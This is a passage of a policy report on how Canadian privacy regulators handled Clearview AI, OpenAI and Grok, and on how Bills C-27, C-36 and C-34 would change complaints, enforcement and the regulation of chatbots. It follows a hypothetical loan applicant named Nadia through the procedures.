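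In February 2020, after critical press coverage, the federal Commissioner opened a joint investigation into Clearview AI with the privacy commissioners of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Clearview's clients included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The company stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, according to Mondaq's *Big Brother's Access Limited*.

In findings published in February 2021, the regulators concluded that Clearview had copied billions of images without consent and for an inappropriate purpose, and called this mass surveillance. Clearview argued that it needed no consent because the photographs were publicly available. The regulators rejected this because privacy law defines "publicly available" narrowly, and a photograph does not qualify just because anyone can see it online.

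The commissioners recommended that Clearview stop offering the service in Canada, stop collecting images and arrays of people in Canada, and delete those it already had. In a letter quoted by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, they warned that the three provinces would seek binding orders if the company refused. The federal Commissioner could warn only of a possible application to the Federal Court. Clearview answered in May 2021 that it already had no Canadian clients. It did not agree to stop collecting images or to delete them, and said it could not tell from a photograph alone whether the person was in Canada.

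### What the provincial orders added

All three provinces issued orders in December 2021. Alberta turned the three recommendations into binding requirements covering clients and individuals in the province, according to WeirFoulds' *Breaking Boundaries*. British Columbia required Clearview to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' images, according to Biometric Update's *Canadian court upholds Clearview biometric data ban*. That wording seems to allow for the difficulty of knowing where someone in a photograph lives, but it also lets the company argue about what its best efforts are.

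Clearview challenged the orders. The Supreme Court of British Columbia upheld that province's order in December 2024. The Court of Appeal for British Columbia dismissed the company's appeal in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), confirming that a provincial commissioner could regulate an American company that collected residents' data. In April 2026 Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal.

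In Alberta, a judge upheld the order in 2025 but partly agreed with Clearview about the law. Blakes' *Alberta Court Expands Scope of the Publicly Available Exception to Consent Requirement* reports that the judge widened the consent exception for publicly available information to cover what people post online without using privacy settings. A company that relies on the exception still needs a reasonable purpose, and Clearview did not have one. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Judicial Reviews* (2021) lists an appeal for 9 October 2026. In Quebec, the courts have not ruled on the merits of Clearview's challenge, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *Scraping the Surface*.

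Because the four regulators investigated together, recommendations and orders can be compared on the same facts. The main difference was who had to go to court. Clearview had to persuade judges that the provincial commissioners had acted unreasonably or had no authority over it, while the federal Commissioner would have had to bring a new case and prove it from the beginning. The rulings in British Columbia and Alberta also clarified how the law applies to other companies that scrape the web, including those that train AI models on the data.

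However, the orders did not produce a quick result, and Clearview was still trying to appeal more than four years after the provinces made them. It made its most visible concession, leaving the Canadian market, during the investigation, before any order was made. The orders mattered for the two recommendations it rejected. If Clearview keeps Canadians' photographs, police in other countries can still search them.

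The British regulator can impose fines but has faced similar delays. It fined Clearview AI in 2022, and the company was still contesting the penalty in October 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The OpenAI investigation began in April 2023, when the federal Commissioner started to investigate one person's complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed their personal information without consent. A month later, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the Commissioner closed that complaint and opened a broader investigation with the same three provinces. This was sensible because the problem affected millions of people, but the complainant no longer had a complaint in the case.

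OpenAI's lawyers provided long written submissions, and the regulators interviewed several of its employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online. From November 2023 to May 2024, the regulators also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that then powered ChatGPT, from a user's perspective in the federal office's laboratory. They do not list an inspection of the training data among their methods, so most of what they learned about that data seems to have come from OpenAI.

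According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), more than 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from scraping publicly accessible websites, and the rest came from licensed datasets. The sources included social media and discussion forums, which can contain information about people's health conditions and political views, and about children. OpenAI also used some of its users' conversations, which human trainers might read, to refine the models.

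The regulators accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but found that OpenAI had collected far more personal information than it needed. OpenAI argued that people had implicitly consented, but the federal, Alberta and British Columbia commissioners disagreed because people who posted online before ChatGPT existed would not have expected a company to train a chatbot on what they wrote.

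The investigation also found that OpenAI had tested the models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but not the general accuracy of what they said about individuals. OpenAI released the models without a finished policy on how long to keep personal information, and it had no schedule for deleting scraped data.

An individual could hardly have discovered this alone. When people ask OpenAI what its training data contains about them, the company discloses only information that it can verify relates uniquely to them. Someone with a common name may learn only that the name appears in the data. Nadia would have a similar problem if she asked a vendor whether its training data included the loans of people like her.

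### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but made many of the changes the regulators wanted. It built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in scraped and licensed data before training. It wrote retention policies, began testing the accuracy of what its models say about people, and added web search so that users can check answers against sources. It also made further commitments with deadlines:

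- within three months, to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account that it may review their chats and train models on them;
- within six months, to make the data it gives people about themselves easier to read;
- within six months, to confirm that it keeps retired training datasets out of the development of new models;
- within six months, to test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' children.

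OpenAI must send the regulators evidence of its progress every quarter until it has met all its commitments. The six-month deadlines fell on 6 November 2026.

These changes affect new models. OpenAI retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, so when the regulators published their findings on 6 May 2026, the models had been out of service for 22 and 13 months. A tribunal considering Nadia's complaint could easily end up ruling on a retired model too. The findings were still useful because the regulators could compare the old methods with the new ones, which would have been difficult if OpenAI had not explained both.

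OpenAI also told the regulators that it could not feasibly remove one person's information from a trained model. Training adjusts billions of numbers over many passes through the data, and the model does not hold a separate record of each person that an engineer can delete. When OpenAI grants a deletion request, it blocks the person's details from ChatGPT's answers and removes them from future training data. Clearview, by contrast, could delete a photograph from its database if it could identify the right one. A regulator that ordered OpenAI to delete someone's information from an existing model might get only the blocking that OpenAI already does, unless the regulator was willing to make the company withdraw the model.

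The four regulators reached different conclusions on the same evidence. The federal Commissioner considered the matter "conditionally resolved", meaning that OpenAI had to keep its promises. Quebec agreed on some issues but considered consent and retention unresolved. Alberta and British Columbia, whose laws have more specific rules on consent, found that OpenAI did not have, and could not obtain, valid consent for the scraped data used to train its models.

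If the Alberta or British Columbia commissioner turned that conclusion into an order, OpenAI might have to withdraw ChatGPT from the province or rebuild its models without the data. Neither did so with the report. They joined the federal office in recommending smaller changes and monitoring the results. A regulator that can make orders may still prefer a negotiated outcome, particularly when an order would take a popular product away from the public.

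### Grok and the refusal to suspend a tool

The federal Commissioner worked much faster on Grok, xAI's chatbot, which is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X added a button for editing other people's pictures with Grok, and users soon created large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. The non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million such images in eleven days, but the Commissioner took no position on that number.

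The Commissioner initiated complaints against X Corp. and X.AI on 15 January 2026 and published findings on 11 June, less than five months later. The Commissioner found that neither company had obtained consent from the people depicted (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). The companies argued that users were responsible for what they asked Grok to make, but the Commissioner disagreed because the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool for commercial purposes. Nobody had to prove discrimination, and both the developer and the platform were respondents from the start, whereas Nadia would have to fight to add her bank's vendor to her complaint.

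The investigation uncovered internal documents that no victim could have seen. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of an earlier image model but did not add the newer one to its assessment until March 2026, eight months after the model's release and well after the scandal. xAI had assessed Grok in general, but not separately the account that posts images publicly on X, where most of the trouble occurred, and had rated the occasional creation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk.

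The companies' figures were less informative. X Corp. had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, while xAI had no reliable way to count the images from its standalone app. X Corp. also reported that its countermeasures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but did not say how many there had been before.

The Commissioner recommended that the companies immediately suspend the image generator until they could show their safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying suspension was unnecessary because they had added better filters and restricted what non-paying users could do. They agreed to the other recommendations, including a yearly independent audit and regular monitoring for new deepfakes. The Commissioner considered the complaint well-founded and unresolved.

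According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Commissioner Philippe Dufresne responded by calling for the power to make orders and impose financial penalties. The Grok case is a stronger argument for orders than the Clearview case, because Clearview had already left Canada when the regulators reported, while Grok was still available and could still produce harmful images. An order to suspend Grok might have prevented further harm, although the companies could have asked a court to put the order on hold.

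### Compliance without litigation

In the three investigations, companies made substantial changes without a court order, which is the best evidence in favour of recommendations.

| | Time from opening to findings | What the company did | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI | 1 year | Stopped serving Canadian clients | Collecting and deleting images of Canadians |
| OpenAI | 3 years | Filtered its training data and promised better disclosure | Consent, in three provinces |
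| Grok | 5 months | Added safeguards and agreed to outside audits | Suspending the image generator |

A company may cooperate more readily when it isn't defending itself in court. OpenAI made employees available for interviews even though it disputed the regulators' authority over its activities before it launched ChatGPT in Canada. A company facing a large fine might have answered only the questions it had to. Recommendations can also include more detail than a judge would want to put in an order, and the parties can revise them as the technology changes.

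The Commissioner can also negotiate commitments instead of making findings. On 3 December 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published a letter in which Meta committed to improving how people recover hacked or disabled accounts. In return, the Commissioner paused an investigation. The Commissioner will end it if Meta does what it promised, but can otherwise resume it after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem.

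It is hard to know how much of this cooperation depended on the threat of stronger action. Three of the four regulators that investigated OpenAI could make orders, so its response does not show what a company would do if neither the investigator nor any partner had that power. The federal Commissioner had no provincial partners in the Grok case, and the companies rejected the most costly recommendation. Google and Clearview also refused to do what the regulators most wanted. Companies seem willing to add warnings, filters and audits, but much less willing to suspend a product or delete the data it depends on. Similarly, a bank facing a complaint about its lending model might agree to more testing but refuse to stop using the model in the meantime.

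### No compensation for those affected

The regulators recommended no compensation in these three cases. Only the Federal Court can award damages under PIPEDA, and only to a complainant. Because the regulators initiated the complaints themselves, someone whose photograph Clearview copied or Grok altered would have to file their own complaint before seeking damages in court.

The obvious alternative is a class action, in which one case covers many people, but an official finding does not guarantee that one can proceed. Privacy commissioners reported in 2020 that the shopping mall company Cadillac Fairview had used cameras in its information kiosks to analyse shoppers' faces without valid consent. Shoppers then sued. In August 2026, British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to let the case proceed as a class action. Booth (2026), in *BC Court of Appeal*, explains that the plaintiffs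 had shown no basis in fact for their central allegation. At the Canadian Human Rights Tribunal, by contrast, a complainant who proves discrimination can receive compensation in the same proceeding.

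## Canada's bills of 2022 and 2026: from a separate tribunal to a single digital commission

In June 2022, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-27, which would have added binding orders and large fines to federal privacy law. The Privacy Commissioner would have investigated complaints, decided whether a company had broken the law and ordered it to comply. A new Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal would have heard appeals and imposed the penalties that the Commissioner recommended. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Its replacement, Bill C-36, drops the tribunal and gives both jobs to a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada (the digital commission). Neither Bill C-36 nor its companion, Bill C-34, was law in December 2026.

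### The tribunal in Bill C-27

Bill C-27 only partly resembled the two-stage model for human rights complaints. Only the Human Rights Tribunal decides whether discrimination occurred, whereas under Bill C-27 the Commissioner would have made the main decision. The new tribunal would have corrected errors of law but overturned findings of fact only for a clear and serious mistake.

Supporters of the tribunal argued that it would be fairer because the investigator who built the case against a company would not also decide the penalty. The maximum penalty was the greater of $10 million and 3% of the company's global revenue, so a bank with revenue of $50 billion could have faced a penalty of $1.5 billion. Supporters also expected the tribunal to be more expert than a court, since at least three of its members had to have experience in information and privacy law.

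Opponents thought the tribunal would mainly help companies delay. A company could have contested a complaint before the Commissioner, appealed to the tribunal and then sought judicial review in the federal courts. The consumer advocate Yuka Sai told MPs that the tribunal was "purpose-built to kill enforcement". That seems too strong, because the bill would have introduced orders and penalties where federal privacy law had neither. But the concern about delay was reasonable, since the Facebook case has lasted eight years without a tribunal and another level of appeal would probably not have shortened it.

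### An AI law without complaints

Bill C-27 also contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. These risks included biased output, which AIDA defined using the prohibited grounds in the Canadian Human Rights Act. In late 2023, the government proposed that AIDA cover systems used to decide whether to provide somebody with a service, which would probably have included the credit model used to refuse Nadia's loan.

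AIDA would have left enforcement to a government minister, with help from an official in the minister's own department. The minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and stopped the use of a dangerous system. People who were harmed, like Nadia, could have written to the minister, but AIDA gave them no way to file a complaint, take part in a case or obtain compensation. Critics considered this one of its main faults.

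The rationale for the omission was that AIDA was meant to prevent harm, and people could still complain under human rights and privacy law. That argument would be more convincing if the bodies handling those complaints could readily obtain and analyse the evidence. Neither of the 2026 bills revives AIDA's general duties for high-impact systems.

### A right to an explanation, without a penalty

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026) would replace the federal privacy law for companies. It would let people ask for an explanation when a company uses an automated system to make a prediction, recommendation or decision that could significantly affect them. Nadia could use this right before she complained to anyone. The bill's definition of an automated system includes those that only assist human judgment, so the bank could not avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve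 each result.

Under section 63, the explanation must indicate:

- the type of personal information the system used;
- where the information came from;
- the reasons or principal factors behind the result.

The company has 30 days to answer in plain language, and can sometimes take another 30. It must also let the person write to an employee who can review the decision, though the bill does not require the employee to change it or give reasons for not changing it.

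Nadia's refusal letter mentioned only her credit profile. If her short Canadian credit history was a principal factor, the bank would have to tell her so within about two months. She would still have time to complain to the Human Rights Commission within its one-year limit and explain how her foreign origin may have led to the refusal. She would not learn how the model treated other applicants, so she would still need the bank's logs to show a pattern.

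She could also request her personal information, which the bill defines to include anything inferred about her. That should cover her credit score. The bank can withhold confidential commercial information from such a request, but this exception refers only to access to personal information, not to the explanation. On a natural reading, the bank could keep the model's weights secret but would still have to name the main factors.

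*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (Rijo, 2026) highlights the bill's penalties, which again reach the greater of $10 million and 3% of global revenue. These penalties don't apply to a refusal to explain a decision, because section 63, which contains the duty to explain, isn't among the provisions that section 113 lists as leading to a penalty if breached. The list also omits section 53, which requires companies to keep information used in a decision long enough for the person to request it. It does include the duty to publish information about privacy practices, including a general account of automated decisions. The bank could therefore face a penalty for not telling the public that it uses such systems, but not for refusing to tell Nadia why one of them rejected her.

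The right is still enforceable. Nadia could complain about the refusal within six months, and the regulator could order the bank to answer. If the bank knowingly disobeyed an order made after a contested review, it would commit an offence and could be fined up to $25 million or 5% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. But a bank could ignore requests with little consequence until somebody complained. Adding section 63 to the list in section 113 would fix this.

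### From complaint to notice of contravention

Nadia would send her complaint to the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner (the data commissioner), a new official who would be one of the digital commission's five members. She would have to present it as a privacy complaint, because Bill C-36 does not itself prohibit discrimination. Her best argument would rely on section 12, which requires a company to use personal information only for reasons and in ways that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The current Privacy Commissioner's guidance treats discriminatory profiling as inappropriate, but the digital commission would have to decide whether to follow that guidance. A breach of section 12 can lead to a penalty.

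The data commissioner must investigate a complaint unless one of 13 grounds in section 98 applies. Several resemble the grounds on which the Human Rights Commission screens complaints, such as bad faith or delay. Others give the data commissioner more freedom to refuse:

- there is "insufficient evidence to pursue the investigation";
- the company has already given a fair and reasonable response;
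- the company belongs to an approved certification programme that covers the issue;
- an investigation is unnecessary in all the circumstances.

The ground of insufficient evidence could be a serious problem for AI complaints. The present law lets the Privacy Commissioner drop an investigation for this reason, but the bill would also let the data commissioner refuse to start one. Nadia's complaint could then fail for lack of logs that only an investigator could obtain. A sensible data commissioner would consider who holds the evidence, and a good explanation from the bank would make this outcome less likely. But the bill contains nothing like the *McIlvenna* standard, under which the Human Rights Commission should not normally dismiss a complaint without investigation unless the complaint will plainly fail.

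Nadia might also be sent back and forth between two regulators. The data commissioner can decline a complaint that another legal procedure would handle better, and the Human Rights Commission has a similar power, so each could reasonably leave a complaint about a biased lending model to the other. If the data commissioner refused to investigate, Nadia would be told why and could ask for reconsideration, but she would have to show "compelling reasons" for it.

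Under section 101, the commission can try to settle a complaint through mediation or conciliation. Its Privacy and Consumer Data Division, which consists of the data commissioner and at least one other member, handles this work. Unlike the Canadian Human Rights Act, Bill C-36 does not keep the investigator out of conciliation, so a bank might be less frank if it thinks the investigator will hear what it says.

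If mediation does not resolve the complaint and the data commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe that the bank broke the law, section 105 requires a notice of contravention. The notice sets out the facts, the provisions breached, any penalty and any proposed order. The order can require the bank to stop a practice, take other steps to comply with the law and publish what it is doing to correct its policies. The bank and Nadia have at least 30 days to ask for a review. If neither asks for one, the law treats the bank as having committed the breach, and the order takes effect.

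Under Bill C-36, a bank that accepted the notice would have to correct its practice without any hearing. This could be much faster than a human rights complaint, which is still undecided when the commission refers it to the tribunal.

### Review by the data commissioner's colleagues

If Nadia or the bank asks for a review, other members of the digital commission decide under sections 109 to 111 whether the bank broke the law, on the balance of probabilities. They can confirm, cancel or change the data commissioner's conclusions. They may hold a hearing, all or part of it in private. Nadia can seek a review even if she has won, for example because the order would require the bank to publish a policy but not to correct the model.

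The bill bars the data commissioner from hearing the review, but it doesn't bar members who take part in the Division's work. At least one of the four remaining members belongs to the Division. That member could try to mediate Nadia's complaint and later help judge it, although members must disclose anything that might create a reasonable appearance of bias. The chairperson, who allocates the members' work, could avoid this problem by assigning someone else, but it would be better if the bill required it.

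Either side can then appeal to the Federal Court within 30 days under section 126, and the court can substitute its own decision. This is better than the present route, which requires a new court case. But the court can order the loser to pay costs, which might deter Nadia from appealing but would hardly deter the bank.

| | Canadian Human Rights Act | Bill C-27 (2022) | Bill C-36 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
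| Investigator | Human Rights Commission | Privacy Commissioner | Data commissioner |
| Who decides whether a breach occurred | Human Rights Tribunal | Privacy Commissioner | Data commissioner, or other members after a review |
| Who sets penalties | Nobody, but the Tribunal can award compensation | Separate data tribunal | Data commissioner, or other members after a review |
| Next step for the losing side | Judicial review | Appeal to the data tribunal | Appeal to the Federal Court |

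Bill C-36's model is closer to a single regulator with an internal appeal than to the two-stage model used for human rights complaints, because one body both investigates and adjudicates. The bill keeps some separation between investigators and adjudicators, but they share an employer and a chairperson. The adjudicators become involved only if someone objects to the notice.

The 2026 bill still keeps the feature of the two-stage model that critics of screening most dislike. A complainant can ask for a review only after the data commissioner has issued a notice. If the data commissioner refuses to investigate, or investigates and finds no breach, Nadia can't take her case to the other members and would have to seek judicial review in the Federal Court, as she would if the Human Rights Commission dismissed her complaint.

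Nobody knows whether the single commission would be quicker. It would remove the need to transfer a file to a second institution and start again. But its five members would also regulate social media and chatbots, and a scandal like the one over Grok's sexualised images could easily occupy them for months.

### Stronger powers to obtain evidence

The data commissioner could obtain evidence much more easily than a human rights investigator, who needs a judge's warrant to compel documents. Under section 122, the data commissioner could summon witnesses, require them to produce "records and things", and enter business premises without a warrant. The Privacy Commissioner already has most of these powers. The word "things" might cover a working copy of the credit model, which would let the data commissioner's own expert test it.

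The data commissioner can also order any organisation with relevant information to keep it until the investigation ends. In Nadia's case, such an order could go to both the bank and the vendor in the first week and cover the logs of all 2,000 applicants, the validation tests and the version of the model that refused her. The digital commission has the same power during a review. A company that deleted the logs after an order would probably be obstructing the investigation, which carries the same maximum fine of $25 million or 5% of global revenue. The maximum for obstructing a human rights investigator is $50,000.

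Nadia could preserve some of the evidence by requesting her personal information from the bank. Section 69 would then require the bank to keep that information until she had exhausted her remedies under the bill, and knowingly breaching this duty would be an offence. The duty covers only her own information, but it would at least preserve her log while the data commissioner decided whether to investigate.

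A vendor that processes applicants' data for the bank must keep the data secure and report breaches, but most of the bill's other duties remain with the bank. If the vendor uses the data for its own purposes, such as training the next version of its model to sell to other lenders, all the duties would apply to it as well, and Nadia could complain directly about the vendor.

The bill also lets the data commissioner require an expert report at a company's expense. Section 118 permits an audit if the data commissioner has reasonable grounds to believe that the company has breached its duties under the bill, or is likely to. Section 119 then allows the data commissioner to require the report, which must come from an approved third party. In Nadia's case, the bank would pay for the $30,000 analysis, which could cover the model's effect on applicants of foreign origin if that was relevant to the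 bank's compliance. An audit leads only to recommendations, but the data commissioner could presumably rely on its findings to start a complaint.

In urgent cases, the data commissioner can propose an interim order. The company and the complainant have at least ten days to respond. Other members of the commission then decide whether to impose it. The Privacy Commissioner had no such power when X and xAI refused to suspend Grok's image generator.

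### Evidence that the complainant may not see

Stronger investigative powers would not necessarily give Nadia access to the evidence. Section 135 generally forbids the digital commission and its staff from disclosing what they learn in their work. They may disclose information if they consider this to be in the public interest, or if it is necessary for an investigation or review or to establish the grounds for a finding. These exceptions are fairly broad, but the commission decides whether to use them, and Nadia has no general right to the logs it has collected.

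The data commissioner must tell the complainant that the bank has received a notice and that she can seek a review, but the bill does not expressly require the commissioner to give her a copy of the notice or the evidence behind it. Without these, she might not be able to tell whether the investigator had compared similar applicants or tested the right version of the model, which could make it hard to decide whether to ask for a review. The commission must publish rules for reviews, including rules of evidence, and could use them to give complainants access to these documents under a confidentiality undertaking. At the Human Rights Tribunal, by contrast, the bank would have to disclose relevant documents to her directly.

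The confidentiality rules would also make it difficult to use the investigation elsewhere. Under section 136, the commission's staff cannot testify about what they learned except in certain prosecutions and in Federal Court proceedings under the bill, so Nadia could not call the investigator as a witness at the Human Rights Tribunal. The digital commission can arrange to share information with the broadcasting and competition regulators, but it could do so with the Human Rights Commission under the same provision only if a regulation added that body to the list. Adding it would be an easy improvement, because otherwise two federal investigators might separately ask the bank for the same logs.

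### When a complainant could sue

Section 132 lets people sue for loss or injury caused by a breach, but usually only after the data commissioner has found a breach and any review or appeal has left that finding in place. They then have two years to start a case in the Federal Court or a provincial superior court. The Federal Court would often be the better choice, because the rules on confidentiality and testimony contain exceptions for proceedings there.

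Unlike the Canadian Human Rights Act, the bill sets no ceilings on compensation. But Nadia would have to bring a new case after the complaint and prove her loss. If another lender had charged her $1,500 more in interest, suing to recover that sum would make little sense unless many applicants sued together. The Human Rights Tribunal, by contrast, could order the bank to pay such an expense when it decided her complaint.

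A company could also avoid this kind of lawsuit by making a compliance agreement with the data commissioner during an investigation, which section 102 allows. The data commissioner then cannot issue a notice of contravention on the same matter, so there is no finding on which to base a claim. The agreement does not require the complainant's consent. The data commissioner may also refuse to investigate complaints from other people because an agreement already covers the matter.

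But if the company signs an agreement only after it has received a notice, section 132 lets people sue unless the agreement compensates them for their loss. A well-advised bank would therefore try to sign before the data commissioner issued a notice. This may be good for future applicants, since the bank might correct its model sooner. But Nadia would lose her claim for damages under the bill because of an agreement she did not make. She would regain it only if the bank broke the agreement and the data commissioner then made a finding against the bank. She could still use other laws, including the Canadian Human Rights Act. Allowing people to sue after early agreements too would remove the bank's incentive to sign early.

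### What chatbot companies would have to do

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) deals with some harms that human rights law does not cover. Its main part, the Digital Safety Act, applies to large social media services and to chatbots that can simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as friendship or therapy. The government can also add smaller services that pose a significant risk. The Act would probably cover a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, but it would not cover Nadia's credit model.

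Cabinet would decide how many users make a chatbot large enough to regulate, and could exclude systems that serve only certain purposes. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of important issues to later regulations. During the debate, one MP defended this by saying a bill covering everything would be 1,500 pages long.

The operator of a regulated chatbot must take adequate measures against several risks:

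- the chatbot communicates harmful content, such as sexual images of real people without their consent or material that encourages a child to self-harm;
- it pretends to be a human being or a licensed professional such as a doctor;
- it uses manipulation to create an emotional attachment that may lead the user to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality;
- it encourages self-harm, suicide or serious violence.

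If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious harm, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to an appropriate crisis service where a human is available at that moment. Operators must also provide a tool for reporting harmful output, name a contact person and publish a safety plan, though they can remove trade secrets from the plan.

These duties require the operator to take measures, so one harmful conversation would not in itself prove a breach. An investigator would need to know how often the safeguards fail and what the operator did about the failures. The operator must keep the records needed to judge its compliance, but the digital commission would decide in regulations how long to keep them and which records to exempt.

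### Complaints and submissions

A person can make a formal complaint under Bill C-34 about only two kinds of content, and only if it is on a regulated social media service. Section 68 covers material that sexually victimises a child or revictimises a survivor, and intimate images shared without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. The person must first have tried their best to get the platform to remove the content. The platform normally has 24 hours to dismiss a user's report or block the content.

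This procedure is strong. The digital commission must order the platform to block the content without delay, unless it dismisses the complaint at the start, for example as frivolous or repetitive. It then hears from the complainant, and from the user who posted the content if it can contact that user, and decides whether to make the order permanent. The complainant doesn't have to prove how the AI system works, because the image is the main evidence.

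Section 65 allows people to make only a submission to the digital commission about harm caused by a chatbot. Parents could, for example, report that a chatbot had encouraged their child to self-harm. The commission may pass the submission to the operator or publish some information about it, but the bill does not require it to investigate, reply or reach a decision. Chatbot users also get less from the reporting tool, because a chatbot operator need only confirm that it received a report, while a social media platform must tell users what it did about theirs.

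Someone may have a remedy under one bill and not the other, or under both:

| Harm | What the person could file | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's model unfairly refuses a loan | Complaint under Bill C-36 about the use of personal information | Order, possible penalty, right to sue after a finding |
| A chatbot falsely describes someone as a criminal | Possibly a complaint under Bill C-36 about accuracy | Order, right to sue after a finding |
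| Someone posts a sexual deepfake on a large social network | Complaint under Bill C-34, after asking the network to remove it | Immediate blocking, then a decision |
| A chatbot makes a sexual deepfake that nobody posts | Submission under Bill C-34, and a complaint under Bill C-36 about consent | Possible action against the operator, right to sue after a finding under Bill C-36 |
| A chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm | Submission under Bill C-34 | Possible action against the operator, but no compensation |

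If the digital commission chooses to act on a submission, it can compel evidence, order a company to change its product, and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day that a breach continues counts as a separate violation. The commission's inspectors can require anyone who has relevant information to provide it, and a warrant can authorise them to search a place remotely. But Bill C-34 lacks the internal safeguards of Bill C-36. It has no rule separating the members who investigate from those who decide, and no right of appeal to a court, so the commission's decisions can be challenged in court only through judicial review.

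MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) supports the general approach, arguing that public regulation is better than leaving parents to sue technology companies after their children have died or been harmed. Preventing the harm is better, and a regulator that receives 200 submissions about the same chatbot may also get more done by investigating its safeguards than by deciding 200 individual cases. But the families should still get an answer. The bill could require the commission to tell people whether it will investigate, and why, without giving each of them a hearing.

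### Researchers' access to data

Outside researchers might find problems that no individual user can see. Under sections 60 and 61 of Bill C-34, the digital commission can accredit organisations whose main purpose is research or education. It can let them see the inventory of data that an operator used to prepare its safety plan. It can then order the operator to give named researchers access to particular data for a project.

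However, the inventory for a chatbot leaves out the most useful data, the content of its conversations with users. Since researchers can request only data mentioned in an inventory, they could learn, for example, how many reports about suicide an operator had received, but couldn't use this procedure to read the conversations. They would have to rely largely on the operator's judgment of what went wrong. Privacy is a good reason to protect conversations, but the bill could let researchers see samples without names under strict conditions, as medical researchers often can.

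The digital commission could obtain the conversations but might not be able to share them. Section 114 treats them as confidential if the operator and the user have agreed to this, and companies can also designate trade secrets and other sensitive business information as confidential. The commission may disclose confidential material if doing so is in the public interest. Material it does not disclose is inadmissible in almost all court proceedings.

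That last rule could hurt a family that sues a chatbot company. Its wording refers to the information rather than the commission's copy of it, so a company could argue that documents it had given the commission could no longer be used against it. A court would probably apply the rule only to the commission's copies and let the family obtain the same records from the company, but Parliament should clarify this before it passes the bill.

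### The dispute over independence

The Privacy Commissioner is an officer of Parliament. Both houses must approve the appointment, and the government can remove the Commissioner only if both houses request it. Under the two bills, cabinet would appoint all five members of the digital commission for renewable terms of up to five years and choose which of them becomes data commissioner. It could remove any of them for cause. The bills would also move responsibility for privacy in the private sector from the Privacy Commissioner to the digital commission.

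The digital rights group OpenMedia is campaigning against the change. Its *Fix Bill C-36* describes the new commission as reporting to Evan Solomon, the AI minister, who is also supposed to attract foreign investment in AI. The bills themselves let cabinet choose the minister, and Bill C-34 lists the Minister of Canadian Heritage as responsible for the commission under federal financial law. But the concern doesn't depend on Solomon, because any minister would belong to a government that wants AI companies to invest in Canada.

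Other critics have made similar arguments. Law Bytes' *Episode 275*, a podcast interview with the former British Columbia privacy commissioner David Loukidelis, refers to widespread concern among Canadian privacy experts. Morin's *Le projet de loi C-36 à l'étude* (2026) reports that the Bloc Québécois supports the principle of Bill C-36 but objects that the commissioner would be accountable only to the government. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* reports praise from some experts and concern from others.

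Cabinet also appoints the members of the Human Rights Commission and the Human Rights Tribunal, who are not assumed to take orders from ministers. The bills give ministers no power to decide complaints, and members have some protection because cabinet can remove them only for cause. But removing a human rights commissioner requires a request from both houses of Parliament, a safeguard the new members would not have. Their terms would also be renewable, so a member who wants another five years may hesitate to anger the government.

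The factors the commission must consider may matter as much as who is appointed to it. Under Bill C-36, the commission and the data commissioner must consider economic growth, competition and innovation, where relevant, whenever they exercise their powers. They must also consider the purpose of the law, the sensitivity of the information and the best interests of children. Suspending a popular AI product will nearly always have some economic cost, so a company could use this provision to argue for a milder order. The Human Rights Tribunal considers cost only as part of an undue hardship defence.

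The government could answer most of these objections and still keep a single regulator. For example, it could require parliamentary approval for the data commissioner, or make terms longer and non-renewable. There is also a practical case for putting privacy and online safety under one regulator, since sexual deepfakes involve both, but this doesn't require cabinet to control the appointments.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

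Bill C-34 had progressed further. The government introduced it on 10 June 2026, and MPs debated it for several days in October. Griffin (2026) reported in *'Waiting too long'* that young people were among those asking for a stronger bill. Geist wrote in early November that the House of Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in the week of 16 November. Schuler wrote in *OpenMedia to CHPC* on 24 November that OpenMedia had testified to the committee and urged it to strengthen the commission's independence. The culture minister, Marc Miller, defended the bill before the committee shortly afterwards, and MediaPolicy.ca wrote on 5 December that it expected amendments.

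The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June, and MPs were only beginning to study it at the start of December, according to Morin. Bill C-34 would create the commission that Bill C-36 would enlarge and rename. The new privacy law in Bill C-36 cannot take effect until that commission exists, so a long delay to Bill C-34 would also delay the privacy law.

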